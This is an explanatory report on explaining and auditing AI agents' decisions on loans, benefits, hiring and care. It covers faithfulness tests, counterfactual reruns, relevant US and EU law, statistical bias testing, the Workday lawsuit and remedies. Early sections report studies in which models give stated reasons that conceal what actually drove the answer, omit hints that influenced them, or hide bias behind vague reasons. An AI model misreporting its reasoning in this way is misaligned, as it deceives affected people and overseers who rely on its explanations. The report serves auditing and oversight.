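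Gema and colleagues wrote the single tool call in advance, so their test covers one step of an agent's work. Evidence on longer runs is more limited. The experiments in *Project Ariadne* (2026) alter an agent's reasoning partway through. In one experiment, the agent had to accept the premise that humans don't cause climate change, and it still reached nearly the same final answer. *Project Ariadne* treats this as proof that the reasoning was a justification for an answer the model already had. The agent may instead have corrected the false premise later without writing this down. With either explanation, someone reading the reasoning would be wrong about what led to the answer.

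The leading closed models have no comparable scores. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reviewed what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish about their models' written reasoning, and found that none of them reports a full set of faithfulness tests. A full set needs several tests because a model can write reasons for an answer it has already reached, rely on computation that the text doesn't reflect, or encode information in its choice of words.

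Developers' published results are mixed. Anthropic's tests keep finding some unfaithful reasoning, but less in more powerful models. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was less faithful than an earlier model's in some scenarios, and that GPT-6 Astra was much better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. Developers may also withhold the raw reasoning from a bank, for example to prevent rivals from training on it.

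### Predicting the next decision

Planted hints reveal only one kind of failure, and better models may stop falling for them. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore tested whether a model's reasons help others predict what it will do next. A second model, the predictor, sees the first model's answer about one patient and predicts its answer about a slightly different patient. It does this without the explanation and then with it:

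gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without).

If explanations raise the predictor's accuracy from 70% to 79%, they provide 9 of the 30 percentage points of possible improvement, or 30%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases from health, business and ethics, explanations provided between 11% and 37% of the possible improvement. A model's own explanations were also more useful than those from stronger models that had given the same answer, so they seem to contain information that another model can't supply.

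This is good evidence that stated reasons have some value, and a developer could use them to find likely faults. They are much weaker support for a single refusal. In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car hit four men instead of swerving into four women, citing the principle that it should not actively intervene. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. Stated reasons can also conceal group bias. In Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues' *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026), some small open models gave more reasons for refusing the same mortgage application when the home was in a mostly minority neighborhood.

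A bank can check a stated reason more directly. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) had models edit a text so that their own answer would change, and then tested whether it did. Each doubling in model size raised the success rate by about 12 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues also found that larger models did better in two open-weight families, but they found no clear trend among proprietary models, so a larger model may not solve the problem. The bank could run such a test before sending each refusal. If the letter gives the card balance as the reason, the software lowers the balance in a copy of the file and reruns the decision. In the electrician's case, the agent would still refuse 19 times out of 20, so the bank would know not to send the letter.

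Training may help too. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) gives the example of a model whose reasoning did not mention the user's opinion before such training. Afterwards, the model first argued for its own answer and then wrote that it was deferring to the user's opinion. However, *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that asking for an explanation can lower a model's accuracy, so a bank should include this request when it tests its agent.

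### True reasons that don't help

A reason for refusal can be true but incomplete, so an applicant who acts on it can be refused again. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) describes a family that applies for public housing in the United States with more than $100,000 in assets and a suitable home of its own. Either fact rules the family out. A language model with access to the rules and the application produced an explanation that mentioned only the assets. If the family brings its assets under the limit and reapplies, the agency will refuse again because of the home.

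In a study by Arunkumar V, fixed rules make the decision and a language model only explains it, so a program can calculate the exact reasons. The study tested 20 models on seven sets of rules. When a refusal had several grounds, the strongest models cited enough of them in 92% to 99% of cases that acting on the explanation would reverse the refusal. With four or more independent grounds, the rate fell below 80% for most of the strongest models and of those that reason before answering. An LLM judge that checked whether the reasons were correct approved nearly every explanation, including the useless ones. A strong judge found the useless ones when told to check whether acting on the explanation would work. A benefits office should check the same thing in its own reviews.

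The housing case also shows why measures of faithfulness disagree. Sufficiency tests whether the cited facts alone would have produced the decision, and comprehensiveness tests whether the decision weakens or changes without them. An explanation that cites only the family's assets scores perfectly on sufficiency but fails on comprehensiveness. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that the two measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order.

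A lender faces a similar choice when factors interact. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a method that compares the applicant with an approved profile and divides the difference in risk score among the factors. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and a high card balance together add 4 to the risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3, and recent credit applications add 2.5. The method splits the joint effect equally, assigning 2 to each factor, so a letter limited to two reasons would list the missed payments and the recent applications. But lowering the card balance alone would take 4 off the score, more than removing either factor listed in the letter. If the recorded balance was wrong, the letter would give the applicant no reason to check it. US rules don't specify how to divide a joint effect, so the bank has to choose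 a method and be ready to defend it.

### Looking inside the model

Some researchers look for causes in the model's internal activity instead of its text. A language model computes with long lists of numbers, and some patterns in them control particular behaviors. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) found a pattern that controls whether a model calls a tool at all, and this pattern carried over to other tools, subjects and phrasings. The model's standing instructions create a tendency to call a tool, and the content of some requests suppresses it. A developer might use such a finding to investigate why an agent skipped the credit report.

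Inspecting the model's internal numbers would not explain why the agent refused the loan. Researchers can isolate the yes-or-no choice of whether to call a tool by using carefully matched requests, but a loan decision combines many facts about one person. Customers of a closed model also can't see its internal numbers. For now, a court would learn more from changing the applicant's file and rerunning the decision.

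### What the law requires

The table shows the main rules as of December 2026. The dates for the EU's AI Act come from Holistic AI's *Article 113*, which reproduces the timetable as amended in July.

| Rule | Who can use it | What it provides | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation B (US) | Credit applicants after a refusal | The specific, accurate main reasons | In force |
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 (EU) | People facing fully automated decisions with serious effects | Meaningful information about the logic, and a way to contest the decision | In force |
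| AI Act, Article 13 (EU) | Organizations using a high-risk system | Enough information from the provider to interpret the output | From 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit and hiring; from 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices |
| AI Act, Article 86 (EU) | People whom a decision based on certain high-risk systems seriously affects | An explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision | Since 2 August 2026, but with uncertain effect before December 2027 |
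| Model risk guidance (US) | Banks | Nonbinding advice on testing and managing models | Revised in April 2026; leaves out AI agents |

The US duty is the most specific. Regulation B, as worded in *Reg B Adverse Action*, doesn't let a lender just write that the applicant missed the required score or didn't meet internal standards. The official interpretation, which Shanklin and colleagues quote, requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The electrician's letter breaks this rule, even though its statements about her card are all true. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her.

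The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces Regulation B, issued two circulars on how the regulation applies to complex algorithms. In one of them, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), it told lenders not to pick reasons from a sample checklist if those reasons were inaccurate. The bureau withdrew both circulars in 2025, but the regulation still requires lenders to give accurate reasons. A revision that narrowed the regulation's discrimination rules left this requirement in place. The revision took effect on July 21, 2026, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*.

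In the EU, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. When the article allows such a decision under a contract or with consent, the person affected can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the outcome. A decision may still fall under the article even if a clerk signs it. In the *SCHUFA* case of 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily.

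*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025) settled much of what such an explanation must contain. A phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court ruled that the customer was entitled to learn which personal data the company had used and how, in a form that an ordinary person can understand. Telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result could be enough, but handing over the algorithm would not. If the company claims a trade secret, it must submit the information to the authority or court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's. The electrician's bank could meet much of this duty with its rerun results, but hardly with an untested reason written by the agent. The European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 in November 2025, in a package separate from the AI Act amendments,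 so lenders should check the current text.

The AI Act's Article 13 requires the provider of a system to give the bank usable information, so it helps the bank more than the applicant. *Article 86* gives the applicant a right to an explanation from the bank, and *EU AI Act Article 86* points out that this right also covers decisions in which a person took part. The July amendments postponed Article 13 and the duty of human oversight but did not mention Article 86, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* confirms that dates the amendments don't address stay the same. However, Article 86 applies only to "high-risk" systems, and the rules that define this category are among those postponed. A lender could therefore argue that nobody can use the right until December 2027, and courts will have to decide whether that is correct. The right also excludes systems that are high-risk only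 because they are part of a medical device, so many patients will have to rely on other laws.

US bank regulators have said less about agents than about older models. In April 2026, three federal agencies replaced their guidance on managing the risks of statistical models (Office of the Comptroller of the Currency bulletin, *Model Risk Management*, 2026). The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", and the agencies plan to ask banks how they use such AI. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell warns that the general duty to manage risk still covers agents.

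### Is accuracy enough?

Software teams can often do without an agent's reasons because they agree in advance on what the program should do, anyone with doubts can rerun the tests, and nobody has a right to appeal when a draft of the code is rejected.

A bank can test its agent on 10,000 old applications and find that it decided 98% of them correctly, but the electrician still won't know whether she is among the other 2%. To find out, she needs to see the facts on file and how they affected the decision. She also needs to know whether the bank used a factor that the law forbids, and what she could change before applying again. A patient also needs reasons to judge whether a recommendation fits their priorities. Someone who would accept a slightly lower chance of survival to keep their voice, for example, needs to know whether the treatment was chosen to maximize survival.

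Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that medicine should value proven accuracy above explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder although its mechanism isn't settled. Convincing theories about the body have also led doctors to harmful treatments. London therefore argues that researchers should validate an AI system for a specific purpose in careful studies, and should not reject it because nobody can explain its output.

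The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin took the opposite view in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). A separate explanation of an opaque model must be wrong in some cases, since an explanation that always matched the model could replace it. Rudin wants high-stakes decisions to come from interpretable models, whose workings people can follow directly. She argues that such models are usually about as accurate as opaque ones when the data consist of meaningful facts in a table. One of her examples uses three short rules about age, sex and earlier offenses to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It did about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary system that American courts used.

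London's argument is strongest where somebody can measure the outcome. A hospital can follow its patients or run a trial, but a bank doesn't learn whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it can't prove that its refusals are accurate. Better models won't fix this, because the outcomes would still be missing. An insurer's refusal to pay for treatment is closer to a bank's refusal of a loan than to London's examples, since it partly depends on what the contract covers, which no clinical trial can settle.

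Rudin's argument works best once the facts are in a table. Banks want agents largely because the facts are scattered across payslips, letters and statements, and a short list of rules can't extract them. Her argument can still apply to the decision, since reading the documents can be a separate step.

### Designing a decision that comes with its reasons

The simplest design uses one agent for the whole task and a log that the bank can replay. The log must store the model version, the instructions, every tool result and, if the provider makes them available, the random settings. A replay must use the stored results, because a credit report fetched next year will contain different data. Auditors can then change one fact and rerun the decision. The four rows of the electrician's table took 80 runs, which may be reasonable for a complaint but expensive for every application. Replay also becomes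 impossible if the provider retires the model, so the bank should test a sample of decisions when it makes them.

Another design links each claim to its evidence. The letter would show the article next to "employer is cutting jobs", and the electrician would see that it named the wrong company. *From Features to Actions* (2026) argues that explanations of agents should cover the whole sequence of actions and the sources of retrieved evidence. A link shows where a claim came from, but not whether the claim affected the decision. The agent could also cite the credit report for the card balance and never mention the article. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) warns that an agent's stated plans and reasons for using tools may be justifications after the fact. The bank therefore also needs the log to see what the agent read but did not cite.

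In the third design, the agent only gathers facts, and an interpretable model makes the decision. The agent fills in a form with a page reference for each entry, and a scorecard assigns points to the entries and adds them up. Suppose the electrician gets 30 points for income, 15 for her years in the job, 15 for a year without missed payments and 5 for her card balance. Her total is 65, and the bank requires at least 75 for a loan. A balance below half the limit would earn 20 points instead of 5, so the bank can tell her in its letter that this change alone would be enough. The card balance is now a real reason for the refusal, and the article can't affect the score because the form has no field for it.

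Arunkumar V's results support this division of work, in which ordinary software can calculate which changes would reverse the decision and a language model can put them into plain words. The design also brings the decision under US bank regulators' new guidance, which covers a statistical scorecard but not the agent.

The scorecard will still produce a wrong score if the agent misreads the balance, so the electrician should get a copy of the form to correct. The form should also avoid fields that require judgment. If the agent has to fill in whether her employment is "stable", the article about Harlow Electronics can influence the answer, and the scorecard will convert that answer into points. Some relevant facts, such as a signed contract for next year's work, won't fit any field, and the bank will need a loan officer for those cases.

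The extra work is probably worth it for loans, public benefits and insurers' decisions about whether a policy covers an operation, since the criteria are mostly facts that a document can confirm. The method is harder to apply to a scan, because the useful information is in the image and a form may lose much of it. London's approach is more realistic for scans. A hospital can show the patient how often the system was right in a trial with similar people, mark the part of the image that led to the finding if tests support that marking, and have a second doctor look at the scan.

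## Testing whether an agent treats groups of people differently

A company can give every rejected applicant a plausible reason and still treat one group worse than another. For example, a recruiting agent might read two applications with the same five-month gap between jobs. It might reject Darnell because the gap raises doubts about his commitment, but invite Connor to an interview because a career break can be a sign of maturity. A reviewer would see the problem only by comparing the two files or by counting several hundred decisions by group.

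An ordinary software test can't catch this, because it compares one output with a result specified in advance, as the test for the delivery fee did. Two good recruiters may disagree about a five-month gap, so nobody can specify the correct result for Darnell. Tests for bias instead compare the agent's decisions with each other.

### Where the difference comes from

A language model learns stereotypes from text that people wrote. If a bank also trains it on past loan decisions, the model can learn the loan officers' prejudices. *De-Biasing Models of Biased Decisions* (2024), a study of methods for mortgage data, distinguishes such prejudice from real differences in the facts that predict repayment. If loan officers used to refuse qualified Black applicants, better training can remove that bias from the model. But if Black applicants have smaller savings because their parents couldn't buy homes,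 an accurate model will still refuse more of them, and most of the remedies would have to come from outside the bank.

The choice of what to predict can also cause bias. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* discusses a program that used the cost of care as a stand-in for medical need. If a health system spends less on poor patients than on equally sick rich ones, such a program will rate the poor patients as healthier.

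Deleting a person's group from the file often doesn't prevent unequal treatment, because other facts act as proxies for it. In a segregated city, a postcode is a strong clue to race. A women's college or a year of parental leave can reveal an applicant's sex, and a graduation date indicates their age.

An agent with tools can also treat people differently when it gathers information, before it makes any decision about them. Suppose 10% of the applicants in each of two groups have an old court judgment for debt. The agent searches court records for half of one group and a fifth of the other, so it finds a judgment for 5% of the first group and 2% of the second. Even if it then applies the same rule to everything it finds, it will refuse applicants in the first group for debt at more than twice the rate of the second.

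Escalating cases to a human can have a similar effect. If a benefits agent approves most claims immediately but sends a quarter of immigrants' claims to a caseworker, the families whose claims are sent on may wait three weeks longer for rent money. The final approval rates could still be identical, so an office that tests only approvals would miss the delay.

### The same file under two names

In a paired test, an employer makes two copies of each application and changes only the sign of group membership, such as the name. The agent decides each copy in a separate session. Suppose the employer does this with 400 applications, and the agent makes the same decision on both copies of 358. It rejects 30 applications only under a typically Black name and 12 only under a typically white one. A standard method, McNemar's test, uses just the 42 pairs with different decisions:

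z = (30 − 12) ÷ √(30 + 12) ≈ 2.8.

If names made no difference, z would be above 2 or below −2 by chance in about one test in twenty. An erratic agent will decide the two cases in some pairs differently for no good reason, but about equally often in each direction. Here the names changed the rejection rate by 4.5 percentage points (18 in 400).

Pairing makes small differences easier to detect because both copies have the same qualifications. If the employer had instead compared 400 real Black applicants with 400 real white ones, and about half had been rejected, a gap of 4.5 points would give a z of only 1.3.

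The test needs some adjustment for an agent that can search, because a web search for an invented applicant will find nothing, or a stranger with the same name. The employer can first give both copies the same stored search results, to test how the agent judges the same evidence. The employer can then let the agent choose its own searches in a closed copy of the system, and compare how many searches the agent makes for each group, which databases it uses, and how often it hands the case to a person.

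Names can suggest class or age as well as race, so a good test uses many names for each group. A paired test also misses rules that apply to everyone but are harder on some groups. If the agent rejects anyone who has spent a year out of work, it will treat a mother and a father with the same gap equally, but it will still reject more mothers because more of them have such a gap.

### Comparing results between groups

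To find such a rule, the employer has to compare what happened to real applicants. Suppose the agent shortlists 60 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.45/0.60, or 0.75. Under the four-fifths rule, a US guideline from 1978, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence that a selection method adversely affects a group.

The ratio ignores the number of applicants, so the employer also needs to know how easily chance could have produced the gap:

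z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for everyone together.

| Men selected | Women selected | Ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 of 100 | 45 of 100 | 0.75 | 2.1 |
| 12 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| 6,000 of 10,000 | 5,400 of 10,000 | 0.90 | 8.6 |

If the agent were neutral, a gap as large as the one in the first row would occur about 3% of the time. For the second row, the figure is 34%, so the employer can't conclude much from 40 applicants. Five months of the same result would add up to the first row. The third row passes the four-fifths rule, but chance almost certainly can't explain its gap, and 600 fewer women made the shortlist than would have at the men's rate.

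The ratio can also look harmless when an agent accepts nearly everyone. If a bank approves 96% of one group and 90% of another, the ratio is 0.94, but the second group is refused two and a half times as often.

Neither number shows what caused the gap. The men may have had more relevant experience, or the agent may have overvalued something that men's applications mention more often. The employer has to find out which criterion caused the gap and whether the job requires it.

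### When two definitions of fairness conflict

Suppose a bank wants its agent to be equally accurate for two groups. In group A, 50 of 100 applicants would repay a loan, compared with 20 of 100 in group B. In both groups, the agent approves 80% of the applicants who would repay and mistakenly approves 20% of those who wouldn't.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 40 of 50 | 16 of 20 |
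| Would not repay, approved | 10 of 50 | 16 of 80 |
| All approved | 50 | 32 |
| Share of approved applicants who repay | 80% | 50% |

The error rates are equal, but 80% of approved applicants from group A repay, against only 50% of those from group B. The bank could make the agent stricter with group B, so that it approves only 4 of the 80 who wouldn't repay. Then 16 of the 20 approved applicants would repay, the same 80% as in group A. But the agent would now wrongly approve 5% of the applicants in group B who wouldn't repay and 20% of those in group A, so the error rates would no longer match.

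More careful programming can't get around this. The share of approved applicants who repay is

tb ÷ (tb + f(1 − b))

where b is the share of the group that would repay (the base rate), t is the share of good applicants the agent approves, and f is the share of bad applicants it approves. If t and f are the same for both groups but b differs, the result must differ too, unless the agent never approves a bad loan.

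The same conflict caused a dispute over COMPAS, a program American courts use to predict rearrest. Journalists at ProPublica found in 2016 that, among people who were not rearrested, the program had labeled Black defendants high-risk about twice as often as white ones. The company that sold it replied that a given score meant about the same chance of rearrest for both groups. Both statements could be true because the two groups' recorded rearrest rates differed. Critics also questioned those rates, since arrests depend on where the police patrol as well as on who commits crimes.

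More accurate models reduce the conflict but don't eliminate it. If the bank's agent approved 95% of good applicants and only 5% of bad ones, 95% of approved applicants in group A would repay, compared with 83% in group B. The gap would shrink from 30 percentage points to 12. No model can predict repayment perfectly, because repayment partly depends on future illnesses and layoffs.

The bank therefore has to choose. Equal error rates matter most to applicants who were refused but would have repaid, while the bank's risk department cares about how well an approval predicts repayment. The law also limits the choice. American employers, for example, may not use different cutoff scores for different races or sexes to even out the results of a hiring test.

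### What studies have found

In 2025, Omar and colleagues published a paired test of medical recommendations in *Nature Medicine*. They wrote 32 versions of each of 1,000 emergency department cases, changing the patient's social and demographic labels but not the clinical facts, and collected more than 1.7 million answers from nine models. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients labeled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended mental health assessments for LGBTQIA+ patients about six to seven times as often as for others. They also recommended advanced scans more often for patients with high incomes. All nine models showed these patterns.

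Some of these patients would have received more care than the others, but not necessarily better care. An unnecessary invasive procedure can cause injury, and a psychiatric referral can delay the diagnosis of a physical illness.

Bias can also differ between models and tasks. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three Chinese models and found that Qwen recommended transferring uninsured patients more often and gave lower estimates of women's need for pain medication. Baichuan was more likely than the other two to leave out ethnic minorities when writing teaching cases for medical students. Patients' education made less difference than their sex, ethnicity, income or insurance.

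An early test of racial bias in lending, by Bowen and colleagues, is now mainly of historical interest. They created 6,000 mortgage applications from 1,000 real records by varying the applicant's race and credit score, and gave them to GPT-4 Turbo. The model recommended refusing Black applicants more often than otherwise identical white applicants. The team estimated that a Black applicant needed a credit score about 120 points higher to have the same chance of approval.

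Agarwal and colleagues' November 2026 audit varied the applicant's neighborhood rather than race, because lenders don't normally tell a model an applicant's race. They paired each of 8,373 real loan applications from areas with large minority populations with a copy set in a mostly white area with a similar average income in the same city. Three of the four small open models they tested rejected the minority-area version significantly more often in most comparisons. The largest gap was in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B rejected 54.7% of applications from mostly Hispanic areas and 34.0% of the same applications when they were set in mostly white areas.

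The fourth model, Mistral-7B, had almost no gap in its decisions but a large one in the reasons it gave for them. When it refused both versions of an application in New York, it gave the reason "Other" in 51.3% of cases for Hispanic areas and 7.7% for white ones. A bank that compared only approval rates would have missed this difference, which matters because an applicant can't correct or contest "Other".

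The applications contained no credit scores or savings, so the models may have relied on the neighborhood more than they would with a complete file. The finance-trained model cited bad credit more often for minority areas, although it had no information about anyone's credit.

In hiring, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found bias in the opposite direction, consistently favoring Black over white candidates and women over men. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, they gave models real résumés under names that suggested a Black or white man or woman, and told the models not to discriminate, using four different wordings. When the prompt contained only the résumé and a short instruction, the gaps between groups were close to zero. They reappeared when the prompt also included a company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page.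 With Meta's description, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash all favored Black candidates, by 6 to 9 percentage points. Across all the tests, gaps reached 12 points.

The gaps stayed about the same after the researchers deleted the phrases about diversity from Meta's page. Asking the models to reason before answering removed the gaps, but adding an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought them back. An employer that had tested only the version with reasoning would have considered the tool safe, and might then have reintroduced the gaps by adding the stricter standard.

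The models' stated reasons did not help find the bias. In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the name changed, and its reasoning never mentioned race or gender. This fits the planted-hint tests, in which models often did not mention the hints that had influenced them.

A large study by An and colleagues, cited by Karvonen and Marks, found smaller gaps of 1% to 2%, even though its prompts included job descriptions and locations. Karvonen and Marks's own tests lacked job descriptions, so a more complete application could either reduce or increase the gap.

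An employer therefore can't assume which group an agent will favor, and should look for differences in both directions. These studies are also a poor guide to how large the gaps are in today's leading models. Karvonen and Marks tested models from 2025 or earlier, and Agarwal and colleagues tested models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, far smaller than those lenders are likely to use. In all three of the lending and hiring experiments described in detail, the model got a finished file and gave one answer. An agent that chooses its own searches could show larger or smaller gaps.

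### Are people any fairer?

Researchers developed the paired test to study people. In an experiment from the early 2000s, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers fictitious résumés, and those with typically white names received about 50% more calls than those with typically Black names. The employers and the models made decisions about different jobs under different conditions, so this result can't be compared directly with the gaps that Karvonen and Marks found. But it shows that giving the work back to recruiters wouldn't guarantee equal treatment.

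Mortgage lending offers a closer comparison. In 2023, American lenders refused 16.6% of Black applicants for standard home loans and 5.8% of non-Hispanic white ones. Differences in income and credit explain only part of this gap. Agarwal and colleagues cite an experiment by Cook and Kazinnik in which language models treated applicants of different races more unequally than lenders had in the past. In Agarwal and colleagues' own audit, models gave poor collateral as a reason more often for minority areas, whereas real lenders give it less often for applicants of color than for comparable white applicants.

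An agent is easier to test for bias than a recruiter. An employer can give it 1,000 pairs of applications in an afternoon, change the system and repeat the test, whereas a recruiter would soon notice the duplicates. But a single biased model can also do more damage, because it can reject the same applicant at every company that uses it. An applicant whom one prejudiced recruiter rejects can still try another company.

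### The Workday case and the new laws

American law distinguishes intentional discrimination from disparate impact, in which a seemingly neutral practice disproportionately harms one group without a good enough business reason. An agent has no intentions that a court could easily examine, so disparate impact is usually the more useful claim.

The most important test is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using its hiring tools and was rejected every time. As Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026) reported in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, the judge dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but let the disparate impact claims continue. She also accepted that Workday could be liable as a legal agent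 of the employers that use its software, according to *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools* (Maynard Nexsen). If that view prevails, vendors won't be able to leave all the responsibility to their customers.

In May 2025 the judge let applicants aged 40 or over join an age discrimination claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked to bring race, sex, age and disability claims for much larger groups. On November 10, Workday opposed the request and asked the judge to break up the age group. The hearing is on March 9, 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

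Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes arguments from Workday that show how hard it is to prove bias from outside. Workday says that employers made the decisions and that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of the 15,000 people. It also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age because the data Workday handed over contain no ages. Nobody can calculate a selection rate for older applicants without that information.

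Workday also points out that applicants reported the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on the disputed features and nearly 500 that hadn't. This is weak evidence because employers made about 27 million offers for 356 million applications through Workday in 2024, so more than nine in ten applications would have failed anyway. Only a comparison of each group's selection rates with and without the features could show whether the software made a difference.

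Federal agencies are less likely to bring such cases because an executive order in April 2025 directed them away from disparate impact enforcement. Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit* describes the order as part of a fractured legal landscape. Private lawsuits continue, and several states and cities have their own rules.

New York City's Local Law 144 comes closest to requiring the calculations described earlier. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen applicants must have an independent auditor compare selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity every year, and publish a summary. The law doesn't require the ratio to reach 0.8, and it doesn't cover age or disability. Penalties run up to $1,500 per violation per day, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026), but a state audit in December 2025 found weaknesses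 in how the city enforces the law.

Colorado has moved away from requiring companies to look for bias. Its 2024 AI act, which never took effect, would have required risk management and impact assessments. The law that replaced it in May 2026 focuses on disclosure and individual rights, as Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology* explains. From January 1, 2027, a company must tell people when automated decision-making technology plays a material part in decisions about jobs, loans, housing, insurance or health care. Someone who is turned down can have wrong data corrected and ask for a human review, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The act sets out how courts should divide blame between a system's developer and its user in discrimination cases.

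*Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported in October that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI had suspended enforcement. Colorado's draft rules still keep the January date, and the attorney general plans to focus on "egregious and intentional violations", according to *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026).

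Individual rights do little to remedy a pattern that no individual can see. Darnell can correct a wrong date on his résumé, but he has no way of learning that Connor had the same gap. California's rules, also due on January 1, give employers more reason to test. They generally require a company to let people opt out of an automated decision or appeal it to a person. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) notes an exception for tools that only assess an applicant's ability to do the job, if they work without unlawful discrimination. An employer that relies on this exception will want test results showing that its tool meets that condition.

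### Which remedies work

Removing names and other group markers is easy and stops the most direct form of bias, but the agent may still infer the group from the rest of the file. Karvonen and Marks deleted the names from résumés and added membership in a college's alumni network. Models favored candidates from Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those from Georgetown and Emory. Mobley's lawyers, by contrast, argue that the Morehouse degree on his résumé could have revealed his race and counted against him.

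A hospital can't delete a patient's sex or age, because they affect the diagnosis. An employer that destroys all information about groups can no longer compare results between them, so it should store this information where auditors can use it but the agent can't.

Instructions are just as cheap but much less predictable. Bowen and colleagues found that telling the model to decide without bias closed the gap in approvals. In Agarwal and colleagues' audit, the effect depended on the model and the wording:

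| Model | Gap without instruction | Obey fair lending law | Ignore the neighborhood | Act as a fair lending examiner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.0 points | – | 5.6 | 14.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1 points | 6.8 | 4.6 | 3.8 |

An instruction can also hide a problem. When told to obey fair lending law, Qwen gave fewer specific reasons for refusing applicants from minority areas and marked more of their refusals "Other". The researchers didn't use the message format on which most of the models were trained, which may have weakened the instructions. The numbers could therefore differ in a commercial product. A bank should keep an instruction only if a paired test shows that it works with the bank's own model and files.

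Changing the model's internal activity worked better in the hiring tests. Karvonen and Marks ran the model on texts about Black and white people and recorded its average activity for each group. The difference between the two averages gives a direction that tracks race, and they found one for gender the same way. While the model read a résumé, they moved its activity along each direction to the midpoint between the groups. The gaps usually fell below 1 point and always stayed below 2.5. The method also worked when the clue was the person's college, although the directions came from texts that used names or stated the person's group.

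The change lowered two models' scores on a general knowledge test by less than half a point, and another model's by 3.7 points. It requires access to the model's internals, so customers of a closed model would have to rely on the developer to make it. The researchers tested it only for race (Black and white candidates) and gender (men and women). Someone would have to find and test new directions for age or disability.

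Monitoring real outcomes is slower, but it covers the whole system, including the agent's searches, its escalations and the people who act on its advice. It can also reveal harmful criteria that no paired test would find. However, an employer that compares many groups every month should expect false alarms. With 20 comparisons and the usual threshold of about 2 for z, a neutral agent will set off one alarm on average. The employer can use a stricter threshold, or run a paired test after an alarm before changing anything.

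None of these remedies replaces the others. For a recruiting agent, a sensible order is to remove markers that the job doesn't require, run paired tests before launch, and compare results for as long as the agent is in use. When the decision is based on a scorecard, an auditor can also check each criterion separately, which is much harder when a model evaluates the whole file at once.

### Rerunning the same pairs after every change

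Rerunning old tests, which caught the coding agent's damage to the shop's loyalty scheme, also works well for detecting bias. An employer can store a few thousand paired applications and run them whenever it retests its agent. Even small changes matter, because in the hiring study a paragraph about company culture was enough to bring back a gap that earlier tests had ruled out.

The set of pairs has to be large to detect small gaps. With 400 pairs and 42 split decisions, the margin of error is about 3 points either way, so the test can't rule out a gap of 2 points. With 4,000 pairs and the same share of split decisions, the margin falls to about 1 point. Some pairs should be new in each test, because a developer who keeps adjusting an agent to the same applications may fix its behavior only on those.

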